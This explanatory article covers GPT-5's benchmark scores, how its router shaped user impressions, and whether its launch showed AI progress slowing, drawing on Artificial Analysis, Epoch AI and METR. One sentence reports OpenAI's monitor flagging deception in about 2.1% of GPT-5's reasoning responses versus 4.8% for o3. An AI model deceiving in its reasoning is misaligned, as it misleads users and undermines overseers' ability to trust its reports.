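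Artificial Analysis had early access to GPT-5 and changed the index in the same week, so it might have seen some of the model's results before it settled on the new mix of benchmarks. It had good reasons for the changes regardless of GPT-5. For example, Grok 4 had already scored 99 on MATH-500, which left the next model almost no room to improve.

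## What the GPT-5 scores were taken to show about AI progress

In the days after GPT-5's launch, commentators used its scores to argue about how good the model was and whether AI progress was slowing. The 24-point gap between its high and minimal settings helped to explain why they disagreed about its quality. The important number in the argument about progress was GPT-5's lead over o3, which was only a point or two.

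### Why users disagreed about GPT-5

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, argued that people using "GPT-5" were not all getting the same model. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted two days after the launch, he wrote that they "sometimes get the best available AI & sometimes get one of the worst", and that the model might even change during a conversation. He cited Artificial Analysis's ranking, which placed GPT-5 first at high effort and below GPT-4.1 at minimal effort.

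He was describing the effect of ChatGPT's router, which picked a model for each request. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article in The Batch, the router chose between a fast model that didn't reason and a slower one that did. The choice depended on the type and complexity of the request, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for careful thought, for example by writing "think hard". Users who had reached their usage limit got a smaller version of either model. Paying users could avoid the router by choosing GPT-5 Thinking or GPT-5 Pro.

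The router malfunctioned at the launch, so some people probably judged GPT-5 by the fast model's answers to questions that needed the slow one. Some people were also angry about losing a familiar model, because OpenAI had removed its older models from ChatGPT without notice. It later restored them for paying users.

Mollick's explanation is convincing, but 68 and 44 are both scores for the API model, so they don't measure the gap that ChatGPT users experienced. ChatGPT's fast model could have scored higher or lower than 44, its reasoning model may not have run at high effort, and Artificial Analysis did not test GPT-5 Pro. "One of the worst" is also an exaggeration for a score close to that of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released only that April.

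The forecaster Peter Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing, and said free accounts didn't seem to get extended reasoning. If he was right, GPT-5's score of 68 was a poor guide to what most people were using.

Effort settings still make a large difference to scores. On version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task.

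### How reviewers reported the scores

The Batch wrote that GPT-5 came first on the index at both high and medium effort, followed by Grok 4 and o3. It described the index as an average of ten benchmarks, but the index had eight at the launch and did not reach ten until 2 September. The Batch may have counted the two mathematics tests that Artificial Analysis had just dropped, or taken the count from a later version.

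Tom's Guide and The Batch both reported the ranking, but only The Batch compared it with results from ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test on which GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4. GPT-5 at high effort scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1, while Grok 4 scored 66.7%, and GPT-5 was well behind on the harder ARC-AGI-2. These results are useful context because GPT-5 led the index by a point or less.

One reviewer, who thought GPT-5 was good but not great, looked at the individual benchmark scores instead of the total. At high effort, GPT-5 ranked first on Humanity's Last Exam (26.5%) and MMLU-Pro (87%), but its 43% on SciCode was behind Grok 4 and the smaller o4-mini. The SciCode result would have been more useful than the overall ranking to someone choosing a model for scientific programming.

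Artificial Analysis had given Claude 4 Opus a score of 64 in July, so the same reviewer was wrong to write that the company didn't test Claude Opus on any of its benchmarks. The company's charts for the GPT-5 launch may have left the model out, but a score of 64 probably wouldn't have changed the top of the ranking.

### Did GPT-5 show that progress was slowing?

Artificial Analysis announced a new high for GPT-5 in its launch article, but wrote in the same article that the gain over o3 was "not comparable" to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Both statements are consistent with the scores, and people on either side of the argument about AI progress could quote one of them.

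The case for a slowdown starts with the name GPT-5. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and expectations for its successor had been growing for more than two years. The Batch cites a December 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5 because the project was straining its computing capacity. Wildeford repeats a rumour that the company had considered giving the name to o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 but judged none of them good enough. He assumed that OpenAI had finally given up on a big leap and released GPT-5 because it was under too much pressure to release something with that name.

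Wildeford also cites two experts who were unimpressed with GPT-5. Daniel Litt, a mathematician, noticed no improvement in mathematical work, and Jesse Richardson didn't find the model good at forecasting elections. Wildeford thinks benchmarks tend to make new models look better than they are, because reinforcement learning most improves performance on the tasks that are easiest to score. If so, a gain of one or two points on such tests is more disappointing than it looks.

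Several of the index's tests were close to saturation, which weakens this case. With equal weights, perfect scores on both MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 would have raised the index score of GPT-5 at medium effort by only 2.7 points. Just over half of the points the model missed were on Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode, so even a much better model could have gained only a few points unless it improved a lot on those two.

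Another reply is that o3 was the wrong baseline, since OpenAI had released it in April, less than four months before GPT-5. Almost three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, so a smaller gain over o3 is unsurprising. This reply is less convincing for the other jump Artificial Analysis mentioned, from GPT-4o to o1, which took only seven months, from May 2024 to the release of the full version of o1 that December. But that gain came from the introduction of reasoning, which GPT-5 inherited. Wildeford thought o1 would have deserved the name GPT-5 more.

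Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had mainly aimed to make GPT-5 useful and affordable, and that it could release much smarter models. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim about smarter models at the time, but there is better support for the claim about usefulness and affordability. GPT-5's input price was low for a leading model, and OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of the reasoning model's responses, down from 4.8% for o3. None of the eight tests in the index measured deception, so reducing it could not have raised the score.

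Other groups' measurements were mixed:

| Measure | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 2 h 17 min | Wildeford's forecast: 2 h 54 min |
| FrontierMath | 24.8% | A new record |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 9.9% | Grok 4: 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, run by Epoch AI | 59% (medium) | Claude Opus 4.1: 63% |
| Deep Research Bench | First | Lead within the margin of error |
| LMArena | First | Slightly ahead of Gemini |

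METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a model by the length of the software tasks it can complete. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate had a wide range, from one to four and a half hours. Wildeford had made his forecast by extending the trend from earlier models, and the result fell well inside his range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. He considered the FrontierMath result on trend too.

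Benchmark results can depend heavily on who runs the test, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, while Epoch AI's first test put GPT-5 behind. Epoch AI now lists GPT-5 at 74%. Its first test ran GPT-5 at medium effort, but the gap between its two scores is large enough that the way it ran the test probably mattered too.

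Wildeford called GPT-5 a "small step for intelligence" and a "giant leap for normal people", who got a faster and more reliable ChatGPT without having to choose a model. He kept his median forecast for artificial general intelligence at 2033 and did not take the small step as a sign that progress was slowing. He did think the release was evidence against a much faster scenario. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people expected reinforcement learning to bring extremely rapid progress during 2025. If they had been right, GPT-5 should have been far ahead of o3.

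A one-point gain on a partly saturated index seems to be weak evidence that progress had slowed, but GPT-5's launch-week results as a whole seem to be fairly good evidence that progress had not suddenly accelerated.

### Both models on later versions of the index

Artificial Analysis changed the index again on 2 September 2025, less than four weeks after the launch. According to its version history, v3.0 added two agentic tests, in which a model has to use tools over many steps. In Terminal-Bench Hard, the model uses a computer's command line for tasks such as recovering a password or training a text classifier. In 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, the model handles customer service for a phone company. A second language model plays the customer, and the outcome depends on whether the customer's problem, such as a broken data connection, is fixed.

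On v3.0 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2025) scored GPT-5 (high effort) at 68, Grok 4 at 65, Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 63 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60. GPT-5's three-point lead over Grok 4 was outside the index's likely margin of error, unlike its lead in August. If all ten tests had equal weight, Grok 4 averaged about 53 on the two new ones, low enough to explain why its score fell from 68 to 65.

GPT-5's clear lead over Grok 4 appeared in v3.0, the version that added agentic tests, but GPT-5 being the better agent may not explain all of it. Part of the lead may have come from a corrected LiveCodeBench score. GPT-5 had done strangely badly on that test at high effort. If Artificial Analysis reran it and GPT-5 came level with Grok 4, the correction alone would have added more than a point to GPT-5's v3.0 score.

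Both models' later scores are below. The v4.0 figures come from Dataconomy and Design for Online, and the GPT-5 figure is for medium effort.

| Index version | GPT-5 (high) | Grok 4 | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2.2, August 2025 | 68 or 69 | 68 | 68 or 69 (GPT-5) |
| v3.0, from September 2025 | 68 | 65 | 73 (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| v4.0, from January 2026 | 42 (medium) | 41.5 | 51 (GPT-5.2, January 2026) |
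| Version not stated, late October 2026 | 23 (estimate) | 22 (estimate) | – |
| v5.0.1, from November 2026 | Not scored | Not scored | – |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 in November, the same as Grok 4 had in July, but on v3.0 it scored eight points higher than Grok 4. A reader who compared only the top scores from July and November would have seen no progress.

Scores dropped much more with version 4.0, when Artificial Analysis removed three tests on which the leading models scored highly and added tests of professional work, factual knowledge and research-level physics. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were about level again, though GPT-5 might have regained some of its lead if it had been scored at high effort.

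In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated GPT-5's score at 23, against a median of 27 for models in the same price range, and Grok 4's at 22, against a median of 28. The company now lists both models as deprecated. It gives no score for GPT-5 on v5.0.1, and Grok 4's page has no Intelligence Index score. Neither model can be placed on the current version, which uses different tests and has much stronger leading models.

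In its report on the third quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis wrote that "any suggestion of progress stalling has been greatly exaggerated". The founders based this mostly on how widely AI was advancing, with more labs near the top and products that could do more work with tools. The report also found that prices had fallen by around half or more among models scoring at least 40. This progress is real, but it is consistent with the company's remark in August that GPT-5's gain over o3 was modest, because prices can fall and competition can grow while the best models improve slowly.

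George Cameron made the same argument in a 2026 talk. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* summarises his evidence as more frequent releases, rising intelligence scores and better performance on long agentic tasks. More frequent releases are weak evidence, since each could bring a smaller improvement. Artificial Analysis also has some stake in the conclusion, since AI developers are among its customers.

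### Progress on a fixed scale

The Intelligence Index could not settle the argument about the pace of AI progress, because its scores fell as models improved. In August 2026 the blogger datamager pointed out that its top score had fallen from 69 to 61 in a year, even though OpenAI's best model had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. To address this, the blogger used item response theory, which lets the makers of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, change the questions every year and still compare the scores.

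The usual form of the method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks at once gives an estimate of each quantity. If every model does badly on a new benchmark, its estimated difficulty is high and the models' ability estimates barely change.

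Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it describes as a single scale for comparing models over time. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, Grok 4 and o3-pro each score 147, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 145. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models when it came out. By late November 2026 it ranked 71st of 242, and the top model scored 173. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's newsletter had reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two scores may differ because the estimates shift as new results come in.

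The best score rose by 23 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, or about 1.5 points a month. GPT-5 scored three points above o3-pro, which was two months older, so the supposedly disappointing release was an improvement at roughly the same pace. Because the scores are rounded, the true gap could be anywhere from two to four points. But if GPT-5 had marked the beginning of a stall, the best models of late 2026 should not be so far ahead of it.

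METR's time-horizon measure supports this. Epoch AI now lists GPT-5's time horizon as 3 hours 23 minutes, which is higher than METR's estimate at launch but within the range METR gave then. The longest time horizon Epoch AI lists for any model is 17 hours 25 minutes, about five times as long as GPT-5's.

The datamager scale gives some support to a milder claim, that progress slowed after GPT-5. It puts o1 at 1200 in December 2024, GPT-5 at 1571 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1900 in August 2026. Scores rose by about 46 points a month in the eight months up to GPT-5 and by about 27 a month in the following year, a little over half the earlier rate.

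This is one blogger's reconstruction from Artificial Analysis's data, and its code was not yet public, so it deserves less weight than Epoch AI's index. It also stops in August 2026. Early the next month, Artificial Analysis (2026) brought forward some changes to its index because the frontier had been "moving so quickly in the past weeks". Epoch AI's 173 includes the models released that autumn, which may be why its scale shows no similar slowdown.
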